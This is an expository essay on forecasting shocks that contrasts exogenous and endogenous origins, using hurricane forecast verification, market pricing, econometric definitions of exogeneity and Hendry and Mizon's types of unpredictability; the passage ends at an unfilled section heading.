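# Can shocks from outside be forecast? The exogenous and endogenous distinction in forecasting

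## What it means to forecast a shock

A shock is a sudden change that pushes a system away from the path people expected it to follow. A system is any set of parts that an investigator chooses to study together, such as an economy, a stock market, a stretch of the earth's crust or the readership of a book, and everything else is outside it. Forecasters commonly sort shocks by where the main cause lies. An exogenous shock has its main cause outside the system, as when an earthquake closes a country's factories. An endogenous shock comes mainly from feedback among the system's own parts, as when rising share prices attract buyers whose purchases raise prices further, until the buying runs out and the market crashes. Some definitions of "exogenous" include unpredictability. Here the word refers only to the location of the cause, so an exogenous shock may or may not be predictable.

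This distinction is associated with two beliefs about forecasting. One is that nobody can foresee a shock from outside, so market prices cannot reflect it beforehand. The other is that a crisis growing inside a system has warning signs. Whether either is true depends on what counts as a forecast.

### Forecasts as probabilities

A forecaster's information set is everything the forecaster knows at a given time. Two people with different information sets can reasonably give different odds on the same event. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 surprised most stock traders but not the officers who planned it. In *Endogenous versus Exogenous Origins of Crises*, the physicist Didier Sornette raises the possibility that insiders saw signs of the invasion and that their trades moved share prices in advance. He contrasts this with the Kobe earthquake of January 1995, which cost around $200 billion.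 Seismologists could not predict it, so traders had no warning to act on.

Most useful forecasts of uncertain events give a probability rather than a yes or no. A single outcome cannot show that a forecast of 30% was wrong, so checking such forecasts takes a long series of them. If they are well calibrated, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center give every patch of disturbed weather a chance of becoming a tropical cyclone within two days and within seven, in steps of ten percentage points. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) checked the 2025 Atlantic forecasts in *Forecast Verification Report* and found that the two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, though slightly too low between 70% and 90%. The seven-day probabilities from 10% to 30% were also too low.

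Calibration is a weak test by itself. Someone who gives the long-run average every time will be well calibrated and will have told nobody anything. For this reason Cangialosi and colleagues also measure skill, which compares a forecaster's error with the error of a simple baseline:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

Forecasts of a storm's path are compared with a baseline model that uses only how past storms behaved and what the present storm has done recently, not the current state of the atmosphere. Similarly, a shock can be called foreseeable from a given set of information if a person with that information can give it a probability that differs usefully from the long-run average.

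For events without a scheduled date, the natural quantity to forecast is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is a constant *h* per year, the chance of at least one event in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*. A hazard of 2% a year gives about 18% over ten years and 45% over thirty. A forecaster could be right about these figures and still not know which year the event will happen. Earthquake science is in roughly this position. *ShakeAlert* (2018), from the United States Geological Survey (USGS), reserves the word "prediction" for a statement of date and time, location and magnitude, and says that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake. USGS scientists instead calculate the probability of a significant earthquake in a given area within a certain number of years.

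Hazard rates can change over time. A precursor is a measurable change that tends to come before a shock and that observers can see in time. It is more useful to a forecaster the more it moves the hazard rate. A sign that raised next year's hazard from 2% to 20% would be very useful, even though no shock would occur that year four times out of five.

### Why a market price acts as a forecast

The simplest case is a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 30 cents, a trader who puts the probability at 50% expects to gain 20 cents per contract and buys, which pushes the price up. Traders who put the probability below 30% sell. The price settles when neither side expects to gain enough from further trading, and it is then a rough probability that pools the traders' information sets. Sornette (2026), in *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory*, cites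 a contract on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of power by March, which grew into a $54 million market on the exchange Kalshi as American forces moved towards the region.

The prices of shares and bonds also contain forecasts, but these are harder to read. Suppose a share will be worth $100 next year if no shock comes and $60 if one does, and the chance of a shock is 5%. Its average value next year is $98. Ignoring interest, investors who cared only about averages would pay $98 today. But most investors dislike an asset that loses money just when their jobs and other savings are in trouble, so they might pay only $96. They would then expect to earn about 2.1%. This extra expected return for bearing risk is called the risk premium.

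The premium makes it harder to estimate the chance of a shock from the price. Someone who treated the whole $4 discount as expected loss would infer a 10% chance, twice the true figure. Past returns also mislead. The holder earns 4.2% in every year without a shock, so after a long quiet spell the share looks like a low-risk investment with a generous return. Historical returns may reflect investors' expectations of an unlikely catastrophe that never came. In *Capital Market Expectations, Part I*, the CFA Institute, the professional body that examines investment analysts, lists this among the pitfalls of forecasting from historical data.

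### Five things to forecast

Forecasting a shock can mean predicting whether it will occur within some period, when it will come, how large it will be, how long it will last, or what effects it will have on people and things. These are separate targets, and a forecaster can get one right and another wrong.

Hurricane Humberto formed over the Atlantic on 24 September 2025. According to *Hurricane Humberto* (Hagen, 2025), the National Hurricane Center first mentioned the weather system that became the storm nearly seven days before it formed. Forecasters raised the chance of a cyclone within seven days above 60% only two days before the storm formed. At that point they still put the chance of one within two days below 40%, and they raised that figure above 60% only twelve hours before the storm formed. For the day and a half in between, they thought a cyclone was likely within the week but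 were less sure that it would form within two days, so they predicted its occurrence better than its timing.

Once Humberto had formed, the Center forecast its path very well. The average error was 43 nautical miles two days ahead, compared with the usual 59 over the previous five years, and 84 five days ahead, compared with 185. The Center forecast the storm's strength much less well. Two days ahead, its forecasts of the maximum wind were off by an average of 26 knots, compared with the usual 10. Humberto went from 60 knots to 140 (about 260 kilometres per hour) in 42 hours and reached category 5, the top of the scale for hurricane winds. None of the Center's first six forecasts put it above category 3, although three included a period of rapid strengthening. The forecasters also overestimated how long the storm would stay strong, so their forecasts after the peak were too high.

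The 26-knot error seems to have arisen mostly because Humberto's strength was harder to forecast than usual, and the forecasters still seem to have known something useful about it. The baseline model, which uses only how storms usually behave, missed the strength by about 40 knots two days ahead, compared with its usual 16.5. Put into the skill formula, Hagen's figures give the Center a skill of about 34% for Humberto's strength at that range, not far below the 39% implied by the five-year averages. For the path, the corresponding figures are 78% and 71%. Cangialosi and colleagues warn, however, that skill figures for a single storm are shaky. Path is also not always easier to forecast than strength. For Hurricane Imelda, which was close by at the time, the Center made large errors in the path but issued excellent forecasts of the strength.

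A storm's effects correspond even less closely to its size. Humberto, a category 5 hurricane, passed west of Bermuda and caused no reported damage or casualties. Earlier that season Barry, which never became a hurricane, brought floods and mudslides to eastern Mexico and directly killed at least eight people, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Barry*. The harm a storm does depends on where it goes, how much rain it drops, and who lives in its path and in what sort of housing. Meteorologists now treat forecasting this harm as a separate problem. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2020) observes that heavy losses occur despite accurate and timely warnings because neither the public nor the emergency authorities understand how the weather will affect them. In its guidelines, it therefore asks weather services to forecast impacts as well as weather, which requires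 research into exposure and vulnerability.

Some forecasts cover a whole season rather than a particular storm. *CSU researchers successfully predict above-normal 2025 Atlantic hurricane season* (2025) describes how researchers at Colorado State University forecast a season's activity from sea temperatures, air pressure, winds and other conditions. They report that these factors explain about 50–60% of the year-to-year variation in hurricanes over 70 years of records. That figure measures fit to past data, which usually overstates how well a model will predict. Still, it shows how someone might know a good deal about how active a season will be without knowing which storms will form or when. A season can also have fewer hurricanes than average but more very strong ones. The Atlantic had five hurricanes in 2025, against an average of seven, but three of them reached category 5, a total exceeded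 only in 2005.

### The claim about shocks from outside

The belief that outside shocks cannot be forecast appears in the CFA Institute's 2026 curriculum, in a reading on capital market expectations. The reading applies it to the trend of economic growth, the long-run average path around which an economy has its booms and recessions. Some changes in the trend are easy to forecast because they follow from slow, visible causes such as an ageing population. The Institute calls changes that arise from exogenous shocks "impossible to forecast", and analysts have trouble even identifying and measuring them until they are well established.

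In the full text of the reading, which appears in the CFA Institute's *Asset Allocation* (2024), Christopher Piros writes that "virtually by definition" asset prices will not have taken in the effect of truly exogenous shocks in advance, but that they will likely have reflected the risk of such events "to some degree". These statements are compatible. In the share example above, the $4 discount reflects the risk beforehand, while the effect, a fall from $96 to $60, comes only with the shock. The example does not show whether actual markets behave this way.

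The claim leaves room for forecasts of a shock's effects. The Institute lists the ability to readily forecast the impact of a shock among the strengths of econometric models (statistical models of how economic variables move together). An analyst who has no idea whether an oil embargo is coming may still estimate how one would affect inflation. The Institute's list of important sources of shocks includes policy changes, new technologies and financial crises as well as natural disasters and geopolitics. Piros's example of a policy change is the overhaul of American business taxes at the end of 2017, which he describes as "not entirely unexpected".

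### The claim about crises from within

Sornette and his collaborators have developed the companion claim most fully. In *Endogeneous Versus Exogeneous Shocks in Systems with Memory*, Sornette and Helmstetter argued that in systems where past events have long-lasting influence, inside and outside shocks differ both in what precedes them and in how the system recovers. They described an endogenous shock as the sum of many small disturbances whose effects build up over time. Anders Johansen and Sornette applied the idea to stock markets in *Endogenous versus Exogenous Crashes in Financial Markets*. They classed a crash as endogenous if it ended a speculative bubble that had become unsustainable, and as exogenous if it followed a very strong disturbance from outside. Sornette later said that, for crashes, the difference lies mainly in how prices behave beforehand.

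Sornette now rejects the aim of predicting exactly when a geopolitical crisis will happen, and asks whether a system has become so sensitive that a small push could tip it over. In the terms used here, that is a claim about a raised hazard rate and the likely size of the response. He also thinks the most important crises are mixed, with a long build-up inside the system and a small trigger from outside. His example is the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. Military strikes set it off, but about a fifth of the world's oil supply already passed through the strait and there was little spare capacity elsewhere. Sornette believes a well-designed monitoring system would have picked up the growing fragility in the news. He wrote this after the event, when it is much easier to tell which signs mattered.

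Shocks that come from inside a system may also arrive without warning. Sornette describes a rival theory, self-organised criticality, in which large upheavals are avalanches that start in the same way as small ones. If the preparation for both looks almost the same, a large shock can be practically impossible to predict even when it comes entirely from within.

The two claims also conflict over financial crises. The CFA Institute lists them as shocks, while Sornette treats bubbles and bank runs as standard cases of crises from within. If both are right, the same crash can be impossible to forecast and preceded by visible signs of danger. Some of this conflict may be about words, because Piros's phrase "truly exogenous" could describe a fact about markets or could exclude by definition any event that traders had partly foreseen. The rest depends on evidence. Which of the five targets does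 "impossible" cover, given that seismologists cannot date an earthquake but can estimate how often one will come? How much of the risk do prices contain if they contain it only "to some degree"? If crises from within do have precursors, do they appear early enough, and with few enough false alarms, for anyone to act on them?

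## Four meanings of "exogenous"

Economists use the word "exogenous" in at least four ways. They may call a variable exogenous because a modeller supplies its value, because a statistician can safely ignore how it came about, because its causes lie outside the system, or because nobody expected it. Only the last meaning concerns foresight. Someone who switches between these meanings can appear to prove that outside shocks are unforeseeable without looking at any evidence.

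### Supplied by the modeller

Every model has some variables whose values come out of its equations and others whose values the modeller has to put in. Economists call the first endogenous and the second exogenous. In a textbook model of the goods market, the modeller puts in the interest rate and the equations give national income. In the companion model of the money market, the modeller puts in income and the equations give the interest rate. If the modeller combines the two models, both variables become endogenous, although nothing about interest rates or incomes has changed.

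A variable of this sort can be very easy to forecast. A model of pension spending might take the number of people reaching 65 as given. The people who will turn 65 in twenty years are 45 now, so a statistician with a census and a table of death rates can estimate how many will reach 65, migration aside.

### Safe to take as given in a statistical analysis

In *Exogeneity* (1979), the econometricians Engle, Hendry and Richard complained that nobody seemed to have defined the term unambiguously, and that this had muddled its connection with causality. They proposed calling a variable exogenous for a particular purpose if an analyst can take its values as given without losing relevant information. In the 1983 version, published in *Econometrica*, they distinguished weak, strong and super exogeneity, which justify estimation, forecasting and policy analysis respectively.

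Suppose a regulator sets the price of electricity for each year after looking at how much people used the year before, and households then decide how much to use:

demand(*t*) = α + β × price(*t*) + *u*(*t*)

price(*t*) = γ + δ × demand(*t* − 1) + *v*(*t*)

Here *u* and *v* are chance disturbances, independent of each other and from one year to the next, and β is the effect of price on demand. In general, an analyst can split the joint probability of two variables *y* and *z*, given their past, into two parts:

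*f*(*y*, *z* | past) = *f*(*y* | *z*, past; λ₁) × *f*(*z* | past; λ₂)

The first part describes how *y* behaves for a given *z*, and the second describes how *z* comes about. Their unknown numbers, or parameters, are λ₁ and λ₂ respectively.

The variable *z* is weakly exogenous for β if the analyst can make this split so that β depends only on λ₁, and λ₁ and λ₂ can take any values independently of each other. The second part then contains no information about β. In the example, an economist can estimate β from the demand equation alone and ignore how the regulator sets prices. This would fail if the regulator adjusted the price during the year in response to that year's demand, because a cold winter would then change both demand and the price.

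Strong exogeneity adds the condition that past values of *y* do not help to predict *z* once the past of *z* is known. It lets a forecaster forecast the whole future path of *z* first and then use it to forecast *y*. The regulator's price meets this condition only if δ is zero. Otherwise, next year's demand will influence the price the year after, so anyone forecasting several years ahead has to forecast price and demand together.

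Super exogeneity is weak exogeneity plus the condition that λ₁ stays the same when someone changes λ₂. Policy analysis needs super exogeneity because people may respond differently under a new policy. Households used to a price fixed for a year, for example, might respond quite differently to one that changes every hour, and the old estimate of β would then be a poor guide to the new policy. Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon (1998), in *Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis*, discuss the implications for the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that relationships estimated under one policy may break down under another.

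The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2010), in *Exogeneity Revisited*, argues that these definitions still leave causality obscure, because a joint probability distribution cannot by itself show what would happen if someone intervened. He thinks super exogeneity amounts to the absence of confounding, which he writes as

P(*y* | do(*x*)) = P(*y* | *x*)

The left side is the probability of *y* when someone sets *x* to a certain value, and the right side is its probability when *x* happens to have that value. The two differ if, for example, the regulator raises prices whenever it expects a cold winter. Pearl also objects to a popular textbook by William Greene, which treats exogeneity as relative to the model. He shows that Greene's criterion, read literally, makes either every variable exogenous or none, depending on how the analyst writes the parameters. This objection applies less to Engle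 and colleagues, who ask only whether some suitable way of writing the parameters exists.

None of these conditions depends on whether people can foresee the variable. In the example, households know the price before the year begins, and it is still weakly exogenous for β. Strong exogeneity even makes forecasting easier.

### Caused outside the system

In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) use "exogenous" to describe where a shock comes from. They believe that endogenous risk, from shocks that the system itself generates and amplifies, does the most damage in financial markets.

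Their main illustration is the Millennium Bridge, a London footbridge that opened on 10 June 2000 and swayed so violently that some people had to cling to the rails. It stayed closed for more than 18 months. The engineers had allowed for the weight of a crowd but not for the way walkers react to a moving floor. Someone walking at a normal pace pushes sideways with about 25 newtons of force, left and then right, once a second, and the bridge swayed at the same rate. Normally one person's push to the left cancels another's to the right, and if everyone's steps were independent, a thousand people would almost never fall into step. But when a gust of wind moved the bridge, everyone adjusted their balance at the same moment, which pushed it further and made them adjust again. With enough people on the bridge, Danielsson and Shin say, they were bound to fall into step eventually. In later tests,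 the movement grew only slightly as the number of walkers rose to 156, then increased sharply when ten more were added.

They also compare the two kinds of risk with roulette and poker. Gamblers' bets do not affect a roulette wheel, so a long record of past spins gives good odds for the next. In poker the result depends on the other players, who watch one another. On this view, and partly contrary to common belief, a risk from outside may be easier to put a probability on because the record of past events remains relevant, while traders who act on a forecast of the market change the market.

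Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, develop this idea in a theoretical model of banks that must limit their risks in proportion to their capital. When banks have plenty of capital, they absorb disturbances, and prices fluctuate less than they would without banks. When losses reduce that capital, the same rules force banks to sell, and the fluctuations become much larger. Most methods of forecasting financial risk treat it as exogenous, so Danielsson and colleagues expect these methods to underestimate risk in calm periods and overestimate it in crises. They base this on the model rather than on a count of actual forecasts. The comparison with roulette also makes outside risks seem easier to estimate than they are, because nobody has a record of thousands of major earthquakes on the same fault.

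### Unanticipated

Macroeconomists who measure the effects of shocks usually want them to be surprises as well. Valerie Ramey's *Macroeconomic Shocks and Their Propagation* (2016) says a shock should be exogenous with respect to the model's present and past endogenous variables. It should also be uncorrelated with other exogenous shocks, so that economists can tell their effects apart. And it should be either an unanticipated movement in an exogenous variable or news about a future movement. *When do common time series estimands have nonparametric causal meaning?* (2019) cites James Stock and Mark Watson's similar definition of macroeconomic shocks as "unanticipated structural disturbances".

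Because news counts as a shock, a tax rise announced in March for the following January is a shock in March. The timing can matter a good deal. In a simple growth model that Ramey uses, a brief, one-off change in the tax rate has no effect on how much capital people accumulate if it comes without notice, but they change their investment immediately if they learn of it two periods ahead.

Ramey lists surprise separately from exogeneity because either can occur without the other. Suppose the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, raises interest rates because it has private information that the economy is about to speed up. The rise is unexpected, but it is not exogenous, because the Fed is responding to the economy.

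Some tax changes are examples of the reverse. *Nonlinear fiscal multiplier controlling for policy and economic regimes* (2026) recounts how the economists Christina and David Romer sorted American tax changes by the motives of the politicians who made them. They classed a change as endogenous if it was meant to offset a change in spending or counteract other current or expected developments, and as exogenous if it was meant to reduce an inherited deficit or promote long-run growth. This gave them 54 exogenous quarterly changes. Past output, government spending and oil prices do not help to predict these changes, but anyone who followed the news could have known about some of them in advance. Karel Mertens and Morten Ravn later divided the Romers' series into changes that took effect within the quarter, which they treated as surprises, and changes that took effect after a delay.

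The public can anticipate a change that cannot be predicted from economic statistics. Olivier Blanchard and Roberto Perotti identified shocks to government spending as the movements that past data could not explain. Ramey argues that people had anticipated most of them.

### Origin and foreseeability

From here on, "exogenous" again means caused mainly outside the system. Exogenous and endogenous shocks can each be foreseeable or not, which gives four combinations. The table assumes the forecaster has only public information.

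| Main cause | Foreseeable | Not foreseeable |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the system | An eclipse cuts the output of solar power | An earthquake closes factories |
| Inside the system | A credit boom ends in a bust | A market close to its tipping point crashes |

A solar eclipse is a clear case of an outside cause, because nothing that happens on an electricity grid affects the moon. Astronomers can calculate its date and path decades ahead, and the grid's operators can arrange for other power stations to fill the gap. It is still a shock to anyone who expected an ordinary sunny day, and solar panels lose the same amount of light whether or not the operators knew it was coming. If only surprises counted as shocks, this cell would be empty by definition, whatever the evidence.

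An earthquake is equally independent of the factories it closes but, aftershocks aside, seismologists can give little more than its long-run odds.

The credit bust is more debatable. During a boom, rising house prices allow people to borrow more against their homes, which pushes prices up further. This takes years and is visible in lending statistics. Danielsson's lecture slides *Endogenous Risk* (2025) quote a suggestion Andrew Crockett made in 2000, when he headed the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Crockett thought it might be more helpful to see risk as growing during upswings and materialising in recessions. If he was right, someone watching credit could tell when a bust had become more likely than usual, though not necessarily in which year it would come. Data would have to show how well this works in practice. The Millennium Bridge is a less debatable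 example of the same combination. Once the engineers had found the threshold, they could be confident that a crowd of 200 would set the unmodified bridge swaying.

Self-organised criticality, in which large avalanches start like small ones, belongs in the remaining cell. Danielsson makes a related point about the stock market crash of October 1987. Fund managers with between $60 billion and $100 billion were using portfolio insurance, a strategy that required them to sell shares as prices fell. The market fell by about 10% between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October. Under the strategy, the funds should have sold $12 billion of shares in those three days, but they managed to sell only about $4 billion. On Monday the market fell by around 23%. Danielsson says that this kind of instability is completely invisible as long as trading stays below a critical level, and that nobody knows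 what that level is.

The 1987 crash does not fit its cell perfectly, because a trader who knew over the weekend about the $8 billion of delayed sales would have had good reason to expect a bad Monday. Chaotic systems are a cleaner example. Even if nothing outside disturbs them, small errors in measuring their present state grow until a forecast is useless.

### Where the boundary lies

The rows of the table depend on where the investigator draws the boundary of the system. An earthquake starts outside the economy but inside the earth's crust, where stress builds up and one slip can trigger another. Several disagreements about the origin of a shock come from different choices of boundary.

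Sources disagree about whether financial crises are exogenous or endogenous because they are studying different systems. The CFA Institute is discussing the trend of economic growth, which analysts usually explain by the growth of the workforce, capital and productivity. A banking panic comes from outside that sort of model. Danielsson and Shin, like Sornette, are studying the financial markets in which the panic develops. Both labels can be right, but a crisis that is exogenous to a growth model may still have been foreseeable to someone studying banks.

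The oil embargo of October 1973 is similar. Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States, which had sent arms to Israel during its war with Egypt and Syria. An American economist forecasting inflation would have treated the embargo as a shock from outside. The governments that imposed it had made a decision, and they knew about it before anyone else did. A historian of the conflict would treat it as a response to what the United States had done, so a system that included American foreign policy would also include much of the cause. Ramey points out more generally that a geopolitical event can be a primitive shock in an economic model and an endogenous response in a political one. She adds that something like rainfall might have caused the war, which would make the rainfall the primitive shock.

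A pandemic is exogenous to most economic models, but epidemiologists model it as a feedback process in which each infected person infects others. Even in their models, the first human case may come from outside, for example from an animal. The economy also affects the disease, since people who stay at home to avoid infection reduce output and slow the spread. A model that covered both would make infections and output endogenous together, much as a model that combines the goods and money markets does for income and interest rates. An economist who treats the pandemic as external can still use an epidemiologist's forecast of next month's cases. This is one way to forecast an outside shock by widening the boundary of what is modelled.

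### Shocks with more than one origin

One can doubt that the distinction between outside and inside is useful, since almost every event involves both. Sornette points out that outside forces constantly disturb most natural and social systems. A large event might come from one strong push, from the system organising itself in response to many weak ones, or from some combination. Even the Millennium Bridge needed a gust of wind to start it swaying. Recessions are more mixed still. *A Typology of Economic Shocks and Applications for Macroeconomic Analysis* (Zhang, Giambertoni and colleagues, 2026) sorts economic shocks into 20 types and treats a recession as the result of several interacting. The 2020 recession started as a public health crisis but set off many other kinds of shock, including government responses that were both endogenous and unprecedented.

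The best reply is that origin is a matter of degree. Danielsson and colleagues accept that the seeds of financial volatility are exogenous, but say that much of its eventual size comes from amplification inside the system. An example from Danielsson shows how one could separate the outside shock from the amplification. A bank owns 100 securities worth $10 each and has borrowed $800, so its capital is $200. It must keep its assets at five times its capital. Bad news from outside lowers the price to $9, which leaves the bank with assets of $900 and capital of only $100, so it has to sell securities and repay debt to restore the ratio. If the price stayed at $9, it would sell $400 worth. But if every security it sells lowers the price by 0.1%, each round of sales reduces its capital and forces it to sell more, until the price settles at about $8.49.

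The news caused $1 of the $1.51 fall and the bank's own selling caused the other 51 cents, so the shock is about two-thirds exogenous and one-third endogenous. If the bank's sales had no effect on the price, the shock would be entirely exogenous, and if they had a larger effect, the endogenous share would be greater. An eclipse is close to fully exogenous, because solar panels don't affect the shadow. The Millennium Bridge's wobble was close to fully endogenous, because the gust mattered very little and another would have had the same effect.

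This calculation is possible because the example specifies exactly how prices respond. For real events, nobody can observe what would have happened without the feedback, so researchers must estimate the shares from a model or from traces in the data, such as how activity builds before a peak and fades afterwards. Intermediate cases are therefore hard to classify, but the two ends of the range are still different.

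### From "exogenous" to "unforeseeable"

An event can come from outside a system and still be foreseeable. Every event is outside some system. An eclipse is outside the electricity grid, and a credit bust is outside an apple orchard. If an outside cause were enough to make an event unforeseeable, nothing could be foreseen. Astronomers can predict an eclipse equally well whether an investigator is studying the grid or the solar system.

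A more careful version of the inference is that a forecaster who uses only the system's own history will not predict an outside shock. This is often true, but it fails when the outside cause is regular or leaves an early trace inside the system. For example, the output of solar panels falls to zero every evening because the earth turns. That cause is outside the grid, but a forecaster who knew no astronomy could predict the fall from a week of output records. Even when the cause is irregular and leaves no early trace, the limit comes from the forecaster's choice of data.

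If "exogenous" means unanticipated, the inference is true by definition, but it doesn't show that the event itself can't be forecast. Suppose investors correctly believe that there is a 20% chance that the Federal Reserve will raise its interest rate by 0.25 percentage points next week, and an 80% chance that it will leave the rate alone. On average, they expect a rise of 0.05 points. The surprise is +0.20 points if the rate goes up and −0.05 points if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, these average out at zero, so investors could not have forecast the surprise. But they did forecast the rise, by correctly giving it a 20% chance.

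A surprise to one group may also be predictable to another. *Dynamic Effects of Persistent Shocks* (2020) points out that a series can satisfy Ramey's definition even if each shock is correlated with the one before. The usual proof that forecast errors are uncorrelated assumes that forecasters try to minimise their squared errors. Forecasters who fear errors in one direction more than the other may not do this, and an outsider who noticed the pattern in their errors could then predict part of the next one.

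If Piros's phrase "truly exogenous" means that investors did not anticipate the shock at all, he is right that prices will not already reflect its effect, but we cannot tell from this definition which events qualify. The shocks on the CFA Institute's list all come from outside the model of growth, but showing that investors could not have foreseen a particular one would require evidence about what they knew beforehand.

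## Three kinds of unpredictability

In *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting* (2014), the econometricians Hendry and Mizon named three kinds of unpredictability that can surprise a forecaster. With intrinsic unpredictability, the forecaster knows the odds exactly but not which outcome will come up. With instance unpredictability, the event is possible but extremely rare. With extrinsic unpredictability, the odds have changed without the forecaster noticing.

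### Chance, rare draws and changed odds

David Hendry helped to explain the three with dice in an article for the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at the University of Oxford. Anyone can calculate the odds for a fair die. Three sixes in a row, for example, should come up on average once in 216 attempts. Chance variation of this sort, in a known distribution, is intrinsic unpredictability. Formally, a variable *x* is intrinsically unpredictable on an information set *I* if

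D(*x* | *I*) = D(*x*)

where D stands for the distribution of probabilities. Someone who has *I* can do no better than the general odds, just as a record of every previous throw does not help with the next one. Even the best single forecast will usually be wrong. The likeliest total for two dice is 7, but, as *Why forecast* points out, some other total comes up five times in six. Of the five things one might forecast about a shock, the only one a gambler loses entirely here is the timing. He can give exact probabilities for whether three sixes will occur in an evening, how high a total will be, how long a run will last and how much money will change hands, but he can't say which throw will start the run.

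Ten sixes in a row should come up about once in 60 million attempts, yet if a billion people played dice every day, somebody would probably get them. This is instance unpredictability, an extreme draw from a known distribution at an unknown time and of unknown size. Dice are not an ideal illustration, because ten sixes differ from three only in being rarer. The idea matters more for distributions with fat tails, which produce extreme values far more often than the familiar bell curve. A value at least six standard deviations from the average comes up about once in 500 million draws from a bell curve. It comes up about once in 530 draws from Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a fat-tailed distribution that Hendry and Mizon mention. Someone who knew the distribution could forecast how often such draws would occur in the long run and how likely they were to exceed a given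 size, but not when the next one would come or exactly how large it would be. (Estimating these odds from a short record is a separate difficulty.)

A rare draw is also unlikely to be followed immediately by another. For any distribution with a finite variance, the chance of a value ten or more standard deviations from the average is at most 1 in 100, so the chance of two in a row is at most 1 in 10,000 if the draws are independent. But the effects of a rare draw can last much longer than the draw itself. If the extreme draw is one day's return on a share, the next day's return may be ordinary while the share price stays at its new level.

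Extrinsic unpredictability is an unforeseen change in the distribution itself. Suppose a cheat has fitted a magnet that makes sixes more likely, and switches it off whenever the other player throws. The other player may not discover for a long time that their calculations are wrong. A player who doesn't suspect the magnet cannot give useful odds on whether or when the change will come, how large it will be or how long it will last. The effects are easier to forecast, because anyone who thinks of the possibility can work out what a loaded die would cost them without knowing whether one is in use.

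Over time, rare draws and changed odds produce different patterns. During the financial crisis, some investment managers complained of several events in a row that were each many standard deviations from the past average. Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, points out that such a run is highly unlikely if the events are independent draws from one distribution. We would expect it if the average has moved, because values that were extreme under the old odds are ordinary under the new ones. Shifts in the average are common. In a VoxEU column, Hendry and Mizon divide British unemployment since 1860 into four periods with markedly different averages, including high unemployment between the world wars and historically low unemployment from the Second World War until 1979.

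An extrinsic change need not be exogenous, despite the similar name. Hendry and Mizon cite the financier George Soros, who argues that traders' changing views can alter the market they are trying to understand, in which case the odds change from within the market.

### Surprises that someone else could foresee

The cheat, of course, knows about the magnet. It is easy to overlook better-informed people like him because of how economists define a surprise. They call the outcome minus its expected value an innovation. If *J* is a forecaster's information set, the innovation is

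*e* = *y* − E[*y* | *J*]

and its expected value, given *J*, is

E[*e* | *J*] = E[*y* | *J*] − E[*y* | *J*] = 0

So nobody can predict from *J* whether the innovation will be above or below zero on average. This is true by construction, however badly informed the forecaster is. For someone with a larger information set *I*, which includes *J*, the expected value is

E[*e* | *I*] = E[*y* | *I*] − E[*y* | *J*]

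which is usually not zero.

Suppose a harbour café sells 140 cups of coffee when a cruise ship docks and 100 when none does. The owner knows only that ships come at random on one day in four, so she expects 110 cups. Her errors are +30 on a quarter of days and −10 on the rest, an average of zero, and nothing in her sales records would help her do better. But the harbour master has the timetable and could predict all her errors. If an economist tested her errors against her sales records and found no pattern, that would show that she was using the records well, but not that nobody could foresee a busy day.

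As long as ships keep coming one day in four, the owner's ignorance makes her forecasts less accurate, but they are still right on average. If the cruise line drops the port, she will go on expecting 110 cups and sell 100, an error of −10 every day. Hendry and Mizon use this point to explain why forecasters who miss a major change can be badly wrong in the same direction for years, even though, by a standard theorem, forecasts based on incomplete information are right on average. The theorem assumes that forecasters calculate their expectation with the odds that actually apply, but after an unforeseen change they are using the old odds.

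Hendry and Mizon think it cannot always be logically impossible to foresee the changes themselves, because a change in a relationship must have a cause. They mention new laws, financial innovation and technology as causes, and suggest that signs of a change might appear in surveys, internet searches and prediction markets. Such changes are often hard to foresee because the cause arrives at almost the same time as its effect. Oil prices, for example, help to explain inflation after the event, but they are at least as hard to forecast as inflation, so adding them to a model may explain the past better without improving forecasts.

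### When the average moves

A location shift is a lasting change in the average level around which a variable moves, and it does more damage to forecasts than most other changes. Consider a variable with an average of 2 that closes half its gap to that average each period, apart from a chance disturbance ε:

*y*(*t*) = 2 + 0.5 × (*y*(*t* − 1) − 2) + ε(*t*)

A forecaster has worked out this equation exactly. Then the average drops to −1, and the variable starts closing half its gap to −1 each period. The table leaves out the chance disturbances and compares the old equation's forecasts with forecasts that simply repeat the last period's value. Errors are outcomes minus forecasts.

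| Period after the drop | Outcome | Old equation's forecast | Error | "Same as last period" | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | −1.50 | 2.00 | −1.50 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 1.25 | −1.50 | 0.50 | −0.75 |
| 3 | −0.63 | 0.88 | −1.50 | −0.25 | −0.38 |
| Once settled | −1.00 | 0.50 | −1.50 | −1.00 | 0 |

The old equation is wrong by 1.5 every period, for as long as the forecaster uses it. When the variable is at −1, the equation treats it as 3 below normal and predicts that it will recover half the distance, to 0.5. It never does. In general, if the variable keeps a fraction ρ of its gap from one period to the next, the average error one period ahead is

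(1 − ρ) × (new average − old average)

which here is 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5. For a forecast *h* periods ahead, ρ^*h* replaces ρ, so the error is −2.25 two periods ahead and approaches −3 at long range. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, derive a more general version that also allows for errors in estimating the equation. Their result implies that if only the speed of adjustment changed and the average stayed at 2, forecasts would become less accurate but would not keep missing on the same side.

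This explains why many economic forecasts keep failing after a break. Most of the models build in a return to a normal level or trend, so after a location shift they continue to predict a return to the old one. In Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, Jennifer Castle and Hendry give the example of Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, which was still predicting that productivity growth would return to its pre-2008 rate long after that growth had stopped. On a graph, its successive forecasts all point upwards from a nearly flat line.

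### What robust methods repair

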